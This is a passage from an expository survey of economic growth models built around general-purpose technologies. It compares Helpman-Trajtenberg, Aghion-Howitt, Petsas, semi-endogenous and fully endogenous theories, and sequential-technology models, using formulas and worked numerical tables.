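More research does not change the long-run growth rate either, but only raises the level of output. If a subsidy led inventors to create 120 components for each technology instead of 90, output per production worker would be a third higher at the end of each cycle. But the next technology would arrive on the same date as before and would still be 1.5 times as good as its predecessor.

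The table does not account for faster arrivals leaving each technology less time to gain components when it lasts only 15 years. If each one ended up with 45 components instead of 90, income in the last column would be half of what the table gives. Growth would still be 2.7% a year, but the economy would need about 50 years to overtake the one with slower arrivals.

The formula also implies that $m$ would have to be about 1.8, a gain of 80% from each technology, to match American growth of about 2% a year with a new technology every 30 years. Past general-purpose technologies produced surges of perhaps 10% to 35%. Much of the gap comes from the assumption that one series of technologies accounts for all growth. In reality, firms also make many improvements that have little to do with the leading technology of their time.

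### Many industries and a second wave

In the basic model, every producer switches at the same time. In *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Helpman and Trajtenberg (1996) let industries differ in how much they gain from the new technology and how soon they adopt it. Each industry's adoption produces its own two-phase cycle, so the economy goes through a sequence of small cycles instead of one large one. Once every industry has adopted the technology, they all resume research on it, and this "second wave" brings a spell of sustained growth.

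Their historical case is the transistor. Makers of hearing aids, radios and computers adopted it first, followed by the car industry and then telecommunications, although the telephone company's own laboratory had invented it. The switching condition suggests one reason why an industry might wait. If it already has many components that work well with the old technology, it needs more components for the new one before switching is worthwhile. Telephone companies had invested for decades in electromechanical switches, whereas hearing-aid makers had much to gain from a smaller part that used less power.

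*Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* also includes simulations of how the order of adoption affects welfare. The second wave matters for the growth rate mainly because it comes so late. A technology may make its largest contribution decades after the first industries adopted it, when many people would expect its effects to be fading. The growth it brings lasts longer than an early surge but is still temporary, because only a limited number of components are worth inventing for any one technology.

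### Aghion and Howitt: chance arrivals and a delayed slump

Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt made the timing random instead of fixed. In the simpler version of their model, in *On the Macroeconomic Effects of Major Technological Change* (1998), a new technology needs only one component before it can be used. Phase one lasts until research happens to produce that component. In phase two, everybody works in production and nobody does research until another technology arrives.

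Later authors disagree about whether the arrival of technologies in this model is endogenous (explained by the model) or exogenous (imposed from outside). Petsas credits Aghion and Howitt with making the arrival times endogenous, while Bekar and colleagues list the model among those with exogenous arrivals. The model's assumptions settle most of the disagreement. The next general-purpose technology appears by accident as people gain experience with the current one, at a constant average rate that Aghion and Howitt assume, so the arrival rate is exogenous. But people cannot gain that experience until the current technology is in use, so research that shortens phase one brings the next arrival forward. This makes the length of the whole cycle partly endogenous, even though research does not affect how long phase two lasts.

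This small change alters what research can do for long-run growth. If research produces the component at an average rate of $h$ per year, and the next technology then arrives at an average rate of $\mu$ per year, phase one lasts $1/h$ years on average and phase two lasts $1/\mu$. Average growth is

$$g=\frac{\ln(m)}{1/h+1/\mu}$$

With $m=1.5$, a phase one of 10 years and a phase two of 20, growth is again 1.35%. If research became permanently twice as fast, phase one would shrink to five years and growth would rise to 1.6%. Helpman and Trajtenberg's fixed dates rule out this effect. The effect is limited, however, because even if research produced the component instantly, an economy would still wait 20 years on average for each new technology, and growth could not exceed 2%.

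The speed-up also has to last for the growth rate to rise permanently. If just one technology's component arrived five years early, all later technologies would come five years sooner, but at the old intervals. Income would end up about 7% higher than otherwise and grow at the old rate.

Raising $\mu$ instead would shorten phase two, but would also discourage research. The inventor of a component earns monopoly profits only until a successor displaces it, so components for a technology with a shorter expected life are less profitable to develop. Phase one would therefore get longer, which would offset at least part of the gain.

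The model also explains wages differently. Nobody does research in phase two, so when a new technology arrives, wages must rise to draw workers out of production. Wages therefore rise as output falls, whereas in Helpman and Trajtenberg's model they stagnate. More research makes the slump deeper and average growth faster. A deep slump after a new technology would therefore be compatible with good long-run prospects, but it would hardly be evidence for them.

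In both basic models, output falls as soon as the technology appears, which is hard to believe when only a few firms have noticed it. In Aghion and Howitt's fuller version, there are many industries, and each needs a template, an example to learn from, before it can begin its own research. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. Only industries that are experimenting move workers from production into research. If each moves a tenth of its workers, the economy loses 0.5% of its production workers when 5% of industries are experimenting and 4% when 40% are. The slowdown therefore comes when adoption is accelerating, possibly long after the invention, and wage inequality rises at the same time.

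### No new technologies, or more people

Petsas raises two objections to both models. The first is that growth stops if no new technology arrives. In Aghion and Howitt's version, it stops because there is nothing left to invent once the component exists. In Helpman and Trajtenberg's version, inventors can continue for a while, but every new component takes sales from the existing ones. With a fixed workforce, the profit on one more component eventually fails to cover the cost of inventing it.

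A single technology therefore has no permanent effect on the growth rate in either model, since growth falls to zero once new technologies stop arriving. It falls all the way to zero partly because the models leave out every other source of progress. In Petsas's own model, growth continues without new general-purpose technologies. But adding a steady background growth rate of 1% would not change the conclusion about a single technology, because growth would still return to that 1%.

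Other theorists tried to explain when new technologies arrive. *Growth Cycles with Technology Shifts and Externalities* (Erikson and Lindh, 1997) makes the timing of shifts between technologies endogenous. In *The cyclical advancement of drastic technologies* (de Vaal, Yetkiner and van Zon, 2002), researchers start looking for a new basic technology when the profits from extending the old one have nearly run out. Once people choose when to look for the next technology, $D$ is no longer fixed, but a permanent rise in growth still requires something that keeps the intervals short.

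The second objection is that both models assume a constant workforce. Petsas argues that if it grew, the cycles would become ever shorter and eventually disappear. In Aghion and Howitt's version, a larger population supplies more researchers, but a technology still needs only one component, so phase one shrinks towards nothing. Phase two keeps its length because $\mu$ does not depend on population. The slump therefore disappears, and growth in the example rises towards its 2% ceiling. The effect is weaker in Helpman and Trajtenberg's version, because a larger population would also have developed more components for the old technology, which the new one would have to beat.

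This objection matters beyond the cycles, because a model in which growth rises simply because there are more people has a scale effect, and in 1995 Jones had found no sign of one in time-series data. Aghion and Howitt's ceiling reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. To keep the cycles as the population grows, a theorist has to assume that components get harder to invent as the economy gets larger, or that a larger economy needs more of them.

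### Whether a new technology must cause a slump

The initial slump became the best-known prediction of these models, and many later researchers took it to be a prediction of the whole theory. Bekar and colleagues argue that this is a mistake. The early theorists built their models to produce a slowdown followed by a surge because they wanted to explain why productivity had grown slowly in the 1980s while computers were spreading. They could draw on the economic historian Paul David's 1990 account of a similar delay with electricity. Kenneth Carlaw, Richard Lipsey and Clifford Bekar had already objected in the 1998 volume that new technologies do not always cause slowdowns.

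Several assumptions produce the slump, including that everyone recognises a general-purpose technology when it arrives and can foresee its value over its whole life. Inventors therefore start hiring at once. Bekar and colleagues point out that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, but there is no obvious date when it became one. People are unlikely to move a large part of the workforce into research on a technology if they don't yet recognise it as general-purpose.

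The models also allow only one such technology at a time, so its cycle becomes the whole economy's cycle. In practice several overlap. Suppose the economy in the 30-year example has two equal halves, each with its own series of technologies, one running 15 years behind the other. At any time, one half is in phase one and the other is in phase two. When one half moves eight people into research, the other moves eight back into production. If total output is the geometric average of the two halves, the slump in one exactly cancels the recovery in the other, so total output never falls.

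Real technologies would not be so neatly spaced, and a large one could still cause a slump that shows up in national statistics. Carlaw and Lipsey claim only that it need not, and the example supports this. Long-run growth in the two-halves economy is still 1.35% a year, so whether a technology permanently raises the growth rate does not depend on whether output falls when it arrives.

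## 1995–2003: Technologies that make research more productive

In Helpman and Trajtenberg's model, better research does not change the long-run growth rate, because the next technology arrives on the same date whatever researchers do. But some inventions, called methods of invention, change research itself. The microscope let biologists study things they previously could not, and the computer lets engineers test designs before anyone builds them. A general-purpose technology that is also a method of invention might raise the growth rate permanently, depending largely on the value of a single exponent.

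### The idea production function

The idea production function gives the amount of new knowledge that a research effort produces, given the knowledge that already exists:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta R A^{\phi}$$

Here $A$ is the stock of knowledge, $R$ is research effort (usually the number of researchers), and $\delta$ is the productivity of research. This $\delta$ is unrelated to the discount factor in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model. $A$ is also scaled differently than in Solow's equation. A 1% rise in knowledge now eventually raises income per person by 1%, so the two grow at the same rate on a balanced growth path.

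The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects the next discovery. Suppose knowledge doubles while the number of researchers stays the same. If φ is 1, those researchers add twice as much knowledge each year. They add 41% more if φ is 0.5, the same amount if φ is 0, and a quarter as much if φ is −2. A positive φ means that earlier discoveries, on balance, make new ones easier, for instance by providing better tools. A negative φ means that they make new ones harder on balance, because people find the easy ideas first.

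Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate of knowledge:

$$g=\frac{\delta R}{A^{1-\phi}}$$

When φ equals 1, the denominator is 1 and growth is $\delta R$. A constant number of researchers then sustains constant growth, and a method of invention that raises $\delta$ by 20% has a growth effect, permanently raising growth from, for example, 2% to 2.4% a year.

With φ below 1, the denominator rises as knowledge accumulates, so research effort has to keep rising as well. If research effort grows at rate $n$, the two stay in balance when

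$$g=\frac{n}{1-\phi}$$

The formula for long-run growth does not include research productivity, $\delta$. A 20 percent increase in $\delta$ speeds up discovery at first, but each further percentage point of growth then gets harder to achieve, and growth returns to its old rate. The level of knowledge ends up higher than it would otherwise have been by a factor of $1.2^{1/(1-\phi)}$.

The three economies in the table all start with growth of 2% a year and then get a 20% gain in research productivity. Starting at 2% requires research effort to grow by 1% a year in the economy with φ = 0.5 and by 6% a year in the one with φ = −2.

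| Years after the gain | φ = 1 | φ = 0.5 | φ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.40% | 2.40% | 2.40% |
| 10 | 2.40% | 2.36% | 2.20% |
| 50 | 2.40% | 2.22% | 2.02% |
| 100 | 2.40% | 2.13% | 2.00% |
| Final gain in income | no limit | 44% | 6% |

When φ is 0.5, the surge fades so slowly that more than half of the extra growth remains after 50 years. By then, income is 16% higher than it would have been otherwise, compared with 22% higher when φ is 1.

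### Five times the researchers

The first models of growth through research, which Paul Romer, Grossman and Helpman, and Aghion and Howitt published between 1990 and 1992, set φ at 1. The growth rate is then $\delta R$, which has the awkward implication that an economy with twice as many researchers should grow twice as fast.

Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, tested this implication against the data. The number of scientists and engineers doing research and development in the United States had risen from less than 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million. If growth had risen in proportion, it would have gone from 2% a year to 10%. TFP growth showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany. It fell in France and in Japan, where the research workforce had more than tripled between 1965 and 1987.

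The longer record of income looks just as steady. Extending the American trend from 1880–1929 to 1987 would overestimate income per person in that year by only about 5%. The statistics are too imprecise to show that growth stayed exactly the same. Jones's 95% confidence interval for the change in average growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from −1.7 to +1.9 percentage points, which includes a rough doubling of growth but excludes a fivefold rise.

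Ideas cross borders, so it may be wrong to count only one country's researchers. Jones answered that research effort rose steeply in all four countries, so adding them together makes no difference. The original models could also still hold if $\delta$ happened to fall as fast as $R$ rose, but Jones rejected this assumption as arbitrary. It would be an odd coincidence, because computers were spreading through laboratories in those decades and presumably making researchers more productive.

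### Two repairs

Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, modified Romer's model so that φ is below 1. In the resulting model, known as semi-endogenous growth, research still produces growth, but the long-run rate depends only on φ and on how fast research effort grows. Since the share of people who do research cannot rise forever, research effort cannot grow faster than the population in the long run. A research subsidy or a better laboratory tool therefore raises the level of income but not its long-run growth rate.

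The other repair keeps φ at 1 and assumes that a larger economy spreads its research over more products, an idea that goes back to the economist Alwyn Young. If the population, the number of researchers and the number of products all increase fivefold, each product improves only as fast as before. Growth then depends on the share of people who do research rather than their number. These models are fully endogenous, meaning that subsidies, institutions and research tools can all change the long-run growth rate.

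Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, treat these theories as special cases of one equation. In a slightly simplified form it is

$$g=\frac{\delta R}{N^{b}A^{1-\phi}}$$

where $N$ is population and $b$ measures how closely the number of products follows it.

| Theory | φ | b | Long-run growth | Effect of a higher δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First models, 1990–1992 | 1 | 0 | $\delta R$ | Growth effect |
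| Semi-endogenous | below 1 | 0 | $n/(1-\phi)$ | Level effect |
| Fully endogenous | 1 | 1 | $\delta R/N$ | Growth effect |

Both revisions to the model explain why growth stayed steady while the number of researchers rose sharply, but they imply different long-run effects of a method of invention.

### Petsas's model

Petsas put a general-purpose technology into a fully endogenous model. In each of the economy's many industries, a single firm sells the best version of the product, and other firms do research to invent the next version, which is λ times as good. The leader charges λ times its costs until a rival takes the market with a better version. If λ is 1.25, a fifth of the leader's revenue is profit.

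The general-purpose technology arrives unexpectedly and spreads along an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

$$\frac{d\omega}{dt}=s\,\omega(1-\omega)$$

Here $\omega$ is the share of industries that have adopted the technology and $s$ is the speed at which it spreads. If $s$ is 0.2, adoption takes about 22 years to rise from 10% to 90% of industries. Nobody in the model decides when to adopt, so the curve is an assumption, although it resembles the historical spread of hybrid corn and electricity.

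An industry that adopts the technology benefits in two ways. Its researchers become μ times as productive, and every later innovation is a larger step, meaning a higher λ. (In Aghion and Howitt's model, μ was the arrival rate of new technologies.) Innovations arrive in an industry at the rate

$$I=\frac{\mu L_R}{\alpha k N}$$

where $L_R$ is the number of researchers, α is the labour that a unit of research requires, and $kN$ is the difficulty of research. Petsas makes difficulty proportional to population because the costs of information, organisation, marketing and transport are higher in a larger market. If the population doubles and the same share of it does research, innovations arrive as often as before. Income per person grows at the rate $I\ln\lambda$, the frequency of innovations times their size.

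Two conditions determine $I$ once the economy has settled down. Everybody works either in production or in research, so with spending per person $c$ measured in units of the wage,

$$1=\frac{c}{\lambda}+\frac{k\alpha I}{\mu}$$

Firms also enter research until an innovation is worth exactly what it costs:

$$\frac{\lambda-1}{\lambda}\,c=\frac{k\alpha}{\mu}\,(I+\rho-n)$$

The left side is the leader's yearly profit per member of the population. On the right, $k\alpha/\mu$ is the cost of an innovation, also per member of the population. The bracket is the yearly return that this cost must earn. It includes the risk $I$ of losing the market to a rival and the rate ρ at which people discount the future, less the population growth $n$ that enlarges the market. Eliminating $c$ gives

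$$I=\frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\frac{(\lambda-1)\mu}{k\alpha}-(\rho-n)\right]$$

Suppose λ is 1.25, $k\alpha$ is 2 and $\rho-n$ is 0.02. The table shows the economy before the technology arrives and after it has reached every industry.

| | Innovations per industry per year | Share of people in research | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.084 | 16.8% | 1.9% |
| Research 20% more productive | 0.104 | 17.3% | 2.3% |
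| Steps of 30% instead of 25% | 0.100 | 20.0% | 2.6% |
| Both | 0.123 | 20.5% | 3.2% |

The research shares are far higher than in any real economy, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism. A 20% gain in research productivity raises growth by 24%, because more productive research also attracts more people into it. This illustrates Petsas's Proposition 2, that long-run growth is higher once diffusion is complete. Growth stays at its new rate even if no further technology arrives, so the rise in the growth rate is permanent.

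During the transition, people cut their consumption to pay for more research, and growth falls at first. The stock market also does badly, because cheaper research makes industry leaders easier to replace. With μ at 1.2, the value of a leading firm relative to the population ends up a sixth lower. The total value of the market grows more slowly than the population while the technology is spreading, then returns to its old growth rate.

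A technology that improved production instead of research would have no such permanent effect. Petsas (2009), in *General Purpose Technologies and their Implications for International Trade*, assumes that a general-purpose technology makes factory workers more productive. In the 2003 model, the labour needed to make a unit of goods affects the level of income but does not appear in the formula for $I$. If every factory became 20% more productive, income would rise by 20% and growth would return to 1.9%.

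### The assumption behind the growth effect

The growth effect in Petsas's model depends on φ being 1, although Petsas never uses the symbol. In the model, each innovation improves a product by 25% regardless of its current quality, and innovation gets harder only as population grows, not as past innovations accumulate.

Changing this one assumption removes the permanent effect of better research. Arnold's *Economic Growth and International Trade* describes an economy with the same kind of quality steps, but in which each success makes later ones harder to achieve. That economy obeys the idea production function with φ below 1. If its research becomes 20% more productive, innovations come faster for a while, but this makes research harder more quickly, and the innovation rate falls back to $n/(1-\phi)$. The same laboratory tool that permanently raises growth from 1.9% to 2.3% in Petsas's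 economy would here raise the level of knowledge by 44% if φ is 0.5, and by 6% if φ is −2.

The literature already distinguished models with "permanent effects" on growth from those with "temporary effects", and Petsas knowingly adopted the permanent kind. His proof follows validly from that assumption but does not support the assumption itself. For that he could cite only limited evidence, mainly a study of American manufacturing between 1963 and 1988.

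Larger quality steps, by contrast, can raise growth permanently even with φ below 1. In Arnold's version, difficulty depends on the number of past innovations, not their size. The number of innovations per year would return to its old value, but each would add more, so raising the steps from 25% to 30% would permanently make income grow about 18% faster. If difficulty depended on the quality that products had reached, this effect would disappear too. Assuming larger steps also comes close to assuming the conclusion, and it is a strong assumption even for electricity, because a single technology must enlarge every later innovation.

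### Estimates of φ

On a semi-endogenous balanced growth path, $1-\phi$ equals the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of knowledge, so these two rates give a rough estimate of φ. According to Ha and Howitt, the number of researchers in five leading economies grew by an average of 4.7% a year between 1950 and 2000, while American productivity grew by 1.4%. With productivity as the measure of knowledge, $1-\phi$ would be about 3.4 and φ about −2.4.

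This calculation assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If they often duplicate each other's work, φ is closer to 1. The calculation also doesn't account for the possibility that research is spread over more products. The number of researchers in the five countries per American worker rose by about 2% a year, which gives a φ of about −0.4. Research spending as a share of American GDP trended upward by only 0.4% a year, which implies a φ of 0.7, or of 1 if the trend is really zero. The estimate of φ therefore depends heavily on how one measures research effort.

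Ha and Howitt think that research spending as a share of GDP is the better measure, and their paper is the main empirical defence of fully endogenous growth. They point out that the growth rate of the research workforce fell by more than two-thirds after 1953. If φ were well below 1, productivity growth should eventually have fallen too, but it had no overall trend. Research spending stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of GDP in every year from 1957 to 2000, consistent with the fully endogenous explanation of steady growth, which requires a roughly stable share.

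They also fitted both theories to data ending in 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995 and forecast productivity from that year to 2000. The semi-endogenous theory's average error was almost twice the other theory's, because it kept predicting a slowdown that did not happen.

The forecasts stop in the middle of the productivity boom that ended in 2004, before the slow growth of the 2010s. The predicted slowdown did come, although that does not prove that the slower growth of the research workforce caused it. If military and space research is excluded, research spending rose steadily as a share of GDP, and a fully endogenous theory would imply rising growth. Ha and Howitt include this research because so much of the computer and aircraft industries came out of defence research, and they find that their forecasting result holds either way.

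The aggregate data may contain too little information. Ha and Howitt's estimates of φ for the semi-endogenous theory ranged from −5.2 to the limit of 1, depending on which features of the data they required the model to match. Neither theory fitted the history much better than a constant growth rate.

Evidence from individual industries is more informative, since researchers in one industry do not have to divide their time among all the products of a growing economy. Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, reports that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that φ was significantly below 1, and even negative, in almost all the industries they studied. This does not settle the matter, because products can multiply within an industry too, and Ha and Howitt cite a study of 41 countries that found a φ of almost exactly 1. On balance, though, the industry evidence makes a permanent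 growth effect like the one in Petsas's model look unlikely.

### How sharp the knife-edge is

Critics of fully endogenous growth also object on principle to its knife-edge condition that φ must be exactly 1 when research effort is constant. Jones called this value a "completely arbitrary degree of increasing returns".

The second repair adds a similar condition, which is that the number of products must grow exactly in proportion to the population. Li (1999), in *Endogenous vs. Semi-endogenous Growth in a Two-R&D-Sector Model*, studied an economy in which some research creates new products, other research improves existing ones, and each draws on the other's discoveries. Growth in this economy is generally semi-endogenous, and is fully endogenous only if two parameters take exact values.

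How much this matters depends on the period in question. Suppose research effort stays constant and growth starts at 2%.

| φ | Growth after 100 years | What happens in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 2.2% | Growth becomes infinite after 1,000 years |
| 1 | 2.0% | Growth stays at 2.0% |
| 0.95 | 1.8% | Growth halves after 1,000 years and keeps falling |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | Growth keeps falling |
| −2 | 0.3% | Growth keeps falling |

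The three values of φ around 1 give very different economies in the distant future, but similar ones for the next century. If φ were 0.95, a 20% gain in research productivity would strictly have only a level effect, but it would eventually multiply income by 38, and growth would stay higher for many centuries. No practical decision would depend on the difference between that and a growth effect. The objection that φ must be exactly 1 is therefore weaker than the evidence that it is not close to 1.

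Dalgaard and Kreiner reject the criticism of fully endogenous models as unwarranted. They point out that if it is right, income will eventually stop growing once the population does, because semi-endogenous growth needs a growing research workforce. Fertility is already falling around the world. In Petsas's example, by contrast, population growth could fall from 1% to zero and income growth would slow only from 1.9% to 1.7% a year. Something other than population growth might keep research effort growing in a semi-endogenous economy. In *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, Jones mentions AI that assists or replaces researchers as one possibility.

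Semi-endogenous models also depend on a knife-edge condition, meaning one that must hold exactly. Horii reports Jakub Growiec's proof that a model cannot produce steady exponential growth without at least one such condition. In Jones's model, the condition is that population grows in exact proportion to its size. This is easier to defend than a φ of 1, since the number of children a couple has does not obviously depend on how many other people there are. Horii mentions one partial exception, a model by Pietro Peretto in which φ can be 1 or more because the growing number of products absorbs the excess.

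In Horii's own solution, measured GDP grows exponentially, but the number of goods, their quality and the quantities people buy never do. Statisticians calculate each year's real GDP growth by valuing that year's and the previous year's quantities at the same prices, and then chain the yearly rates together. In Horii's model φ is 0, so a constant number of researchers creates the same number of new goods every year. As a good gets older, its quality-adjusted price falls relative to the newest goods, and people eventually spend little on it. Measured growth can then stay at a constant positive rate forever. Horii argues that this growth is not just a statistical artefact, because people may value access to new goods more than any increase in their budget for old ones.

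In Horii's model, sustained growth no longer depends on a knife-edge condition, but a better method of invention still does not by itself raise the growth rate permanently. In the steady state, the number of new goods per year cancels out of the formula for growth. The growth rate equals the average rate at which existing goods get cheaper relative to the newest ones, weighted by how much people spend on them. Suppose that rate is 2% a year and a better research tool doubles the flow of new goods from 10 to 20 a year. Once the economy has adjusted, it has twice as many goods of every age, but measured growth is still 2%. The tool would raise growth permanently only if it also made prices fall faster, for instance because each good now competed with twice as many newer ones.

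## 2003–2014: Sequences of technologies that grow out of earlier knowledge

In the models of the 1990s, general-purpose technologies arrive at fixed intervals or at a constant average rate. Growth averages $\ln(m)/D$, so it rises permanently only if technologies become permanently larger or more frequent, and the models give no reason why they should. Real technologies, however, build on earlier ones. Gutenberg derived his movable type from the stamps that jewellers used to mark their work, modelled his press on the wine press, and printed on paper that already existed. Watt's steam engine improved on Newcomen's, and the computer needed electricity. From these examples, Schaefer, Schiess and Wehrli (2014) argue in *Long-Term Growth Driven by a Sequence of General Purpose Technologies* that accumulated knowledge makes the next general-purpose technology arrive sooner. If so, technologies might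 arrive ever faster, and growth might rise with them.

Their model is one of several from these years that include a long series of technologies instead of a single one. In the long run, growth in these models gradually falls to zero, continues at an uneven pace, or rises for centuries, depending on how new knowledge builds on old.

### Technologies that accumulate side by side

In *How to Sow and Reap as You Go* (van Zon, Fortune and Kronenberg, 2003), a general-purpose technology begins as a core, which basic research produces at random moments. Applied research then adds peripherals. De Vaal and colleagues, who present a related model, give the example of a microprocessor as the core, with hardware and software built around it. Luck determines how profitable a core is and how far researchers can extend it. A core that attracts too few peripherals never becomes a general-purpose technology.

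As in that related model, researchers alternate between basic and applied work, depending on which pays better. When a promising core arrives, they move into applied research, which delays the discovery of the next core. Growth therefore moves in cycles. It can do so even when no new technology arrives, because researchers sometimes return to expanding several older technologies in turn.

Old technologies never disappear in this model. Every successful one contributes to a composite stock of capital, which firms combine with labour to make final goods. A simplified version with illustrative numbers is

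$$Y=L^{0.7}K^{0.3},\qquad K=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{x_i}\Big)^{2}$$

where $x_i$ is the capital that uses technology $i$ and $n$ is the number of technologies so far. If firms divide a fixed amount of capital equally among equally good technologies, $K$ is proportional to $n$ and output to $n^{0.3}$. The second technology then raises output by 23%, the third by 13% and the eleventh by only 3%. With one arrival every 30 years, growth falls from about 0.7% a year to 0.1%.

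Bekar and colleagues confirm that growth in the full model tends to zero, but they think the model gets the history wrong, because nothing in the historical record suggests that each general-purpose technology matters less than the last. They also object that the technologies in the model always complement one another, whereas electricity competed with steam, and steam with the waterwheel.

Even so, in this model new technologies can arrive faster and faster without raising the growth rate. In the simplified version, growth stays constant only if the number of technologies rises by a constant percentage, so the intervals between them must keep shrinking to prevent growth from slowing. If the number rises by 3% a year, output grows by 0.9% a year.

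### Research sectors that feed one another

Carlaw and Lipsey, who had already objected to the idea that every new technology causes a slump, published models in 2006 and 2011 in which growth continues indefinitely. In these models, an economy divides a fixed supply of land and labour among pure research, applied research and the production of consumer goods. Pure research adds to a stock of knowledge that has no immediate use. From time to time, a random draw turns that stock into a new general-purpose technology. Applied researchers use the technology to produce practical knowledge, most of which is used to make consumer goods, while the rest makes pure research more productive.

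With a single technology in use, the equations for each year's output of pure knowledge $g$, applied knowledge $a$ and consumer goods $c$ are roughly

$$g=(0.05A)^{\sigma}\,r_g^{\,0.3},\qquad a=G^{\beta}\,r_a^{\,0.3},\qquad c=0.95A\,r_c^{\,0.3}$$

Here $A$ is the stock of applied knowledge, $G$ is the efficiency of the general-purpose technology, and each $r$ is the land and labour that a sector uses. The numbers come from the 2011 model, in which 5% of applied knowledge helps pure research and both stocks of knowledge lose 2.5% of their value each year.

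Growth lasts because Carlaw and Lipsey set the exponents σ and β at 1, which means constant returns to knowledge. If applied knowledge doubles, pure research yields twice as much. The stock of pure knowledge eventually doubles too, which makes later general-purpose technologies twice as efficient and doubles the yield of applied research. This cycle can repeat forever without weakening. If both exponents were 0.9, doubling applied knowledge would eventually raise the yield of applied research by only 75%. With no more land or labour to add, growth would slow until research only replaced knowledge that was going out of date.

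No activity in the model needs increasing returns to accumulated knowledge, which Bekar and colleagues, two of whom built the model, count as an advantage. But the model does need constant returns, as the idea production function does when φ is 1, so the objection to that exact value also applies here.

The loop also determines what can raise growth permanently. Suppose new technologies arrive regularly enough for $G$ to keep pace with pure knowledge, and growth is 2% a year. If applied research became permanently 20% more productive, growth would rise to about 2.4% and stay there. One unusually good technology would have only a level effect, raising all later knowledge by some fixed proportion, because the next technology would still come from the same loop.

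If no more technologies arrive, growth eventually stops. Existing technologies keep improving and applied researchers keep finding uses for them, but both have diminishing returns. Carlaw and Lipsey simulated a government that funded only pure research and then moved its entire research budget, 3.78% of GDP, to applied research. Income at first grew faster than under any other policy they tried. After about 50 periods, it fell below the income of an economy that had split the money evenly between the two, and its growth eventually dropped to zero.

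The 2011 model has several general-purpose technologies in use at once. They belong to classes, such as power sources or materials, and technologies compete within a class and cooperate across classes. In the early 1900s, for example, some textile mills were adopting electricity while most still ran on steam and quite a few on waterwheels. The simulated economy has three classes, with a laboratory for each, and three applied research facilities, which each use one technology from every class. A facility adopts a new technology when

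$$\nu_{\text{new}}\,G_{\text{new}}\;\geq\;\nu_{\text{old}}\,G_{\text{old}}$$

where ν measures how well a technology suits that facility. The facility can judge this in advance, but it cannot foresee how well the newcomer will work with its other technologies. Output therefore jumps at some adoptions and falls at others. Even a good technology takes more than a century to approach its full potential.

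Growth in these simulations averages between 1.5% and 2% a year and keeps fluctuating. Bekar and colleagues report that the arrival of a particular technology usually produces no recognisable change in GDP, and that measured TFP does not track the true state of technology, which in a simulation is known exactly. But growth has no upward trend. More knowledge makes the next technology better but does not shorten the expected wait for it, which stays at 30 years in the 2006 model and about 35 years per class in the 2011 model.

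### A chance of discovery that rises with knowledge

Schaefer and colleagues changed that assumption. In their model, as in Petsas's, firms win temporary monopolies by improving existing products, here in steps of 8%. A general-purpose technology makes research more productive by a factor $B$ but does not help produce goods, so every such technology in the model is a method of invention.

The same factor governs the arrival of the next technology. The expected number of arrivals in a year is

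$$\lambda=0.0045\,B$$

so the expected wait is $1/\lambda$ years. When $B$ is 1, the economy can expect to wait 222 years, and when $B$ is 20, about 11 years. Applied knowledge enters through $B$ itself, which rises along an S-shaped curve as firms learn to use the current technology in their research. More knowledge means a higher $B$, and a higher $B$ means both faster improvement today and an earlier successor.

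A new technology usually starts at a lower $B$ than its mature predecessor had reached, and growth drops for a while. The size of the drop depends on how much of the old knowledge remains useful. Schaefer and colleagues use a parameter that runs from near 0, where almost all of it carries over, to 1, where none does. They set it at 0.05, so their economy loses little experience when it changes technology. If no knowledge carried over, each new technology would start at the lowest $B$, 1, and two centuries of rising growth would be much harder to produce. They concede that the true value probably differs from one technology to the next.

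Firms enter research until the expected profit just covers the cost. In any year, the probability that a given product improves is then

$$p=\frac{\pi B-r\zeta}{\zeta+\pi B}$$

where $r$ is the interest rate, ζ is the basic cost of research, and π is the basic profit from a monopoly. A higher $B$ raises $p$, but by less and less. When research is very productive, a successful firm can expect a rival to displace it soon, so each success is worth less.

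The quality that products have already reached does not appear in this formula. Better products are harder to improve, but they also earn more, and Schaefer and colleagues assume that the two effects cancel exactly. Firms pay for research in goods instead of hiring from a fixed pool of researchers, so research spending can grow with the economy and keep up with the rising difficulty. As with φ, a small departure from exact cancellation changes the long-run result. If difficulty rose even slightly faster than profits, growth would fade unless $B$ kept rising to compensate.

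Output grows at the rate

$$\gamma=\left(q^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}-1\right)p$$

With a quality step $q$ of 1.08 and a capital share α of 0.3, the bracket equals 0.0335. Output would therefore rise by 3.35% if every product improved in the same year, and by about 1.7% if half of them did.

The paper's formulas and parameter values give the following figures. The last column shows the expected wait if $B$ stayed where it was.

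| Research productivity $B$ | Chance that a product improves in a year | Growth | Expected wait for the next technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.17% | 222 years |
| 6 | 31% | 1.06% | 37 years |
| 20 | 62% | 2.06% | 11 years |
| 40 | 76% | 2.56% | 6 years |
| 80 | 87% | 2.91% | 3 years |

Growth in this economy rises over the long run because successive technologies reach higher levels of $B$ than earlier ones did. The arrival of a new technology can itself slow growth, from 2.6% to 2.1% if $B$ drops from 40 to 20. $B$ falls only when a new technology replaces the current one, so an economy that has reached a $B$ of 40 and never gets another general-purpose technology keeps growing by at least 2.6% a year. A technology that lifts $B$ above its old level therefore has a true growth effect, as in Petsas's model. In Carlaw and Lipsey's economy, growth would die out if no new general-purpose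 technologies arrived.

### Two centuries in a thousand simulations

Schaefer and colleagues fitted the model to the years 1809 to 2008, with one period per year. They wanted it to produce about 11 general-purpose technologies, four in the nineteenth century and seven in the twentieth. They also wanted growth to end near 2.9%, their figure for the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), and research spending near 2.3% of GDP. They took the interest rate and the capital share from standard sources, then adjusted the other parameters until the average of 1,000 simulation runs came close to these targets.

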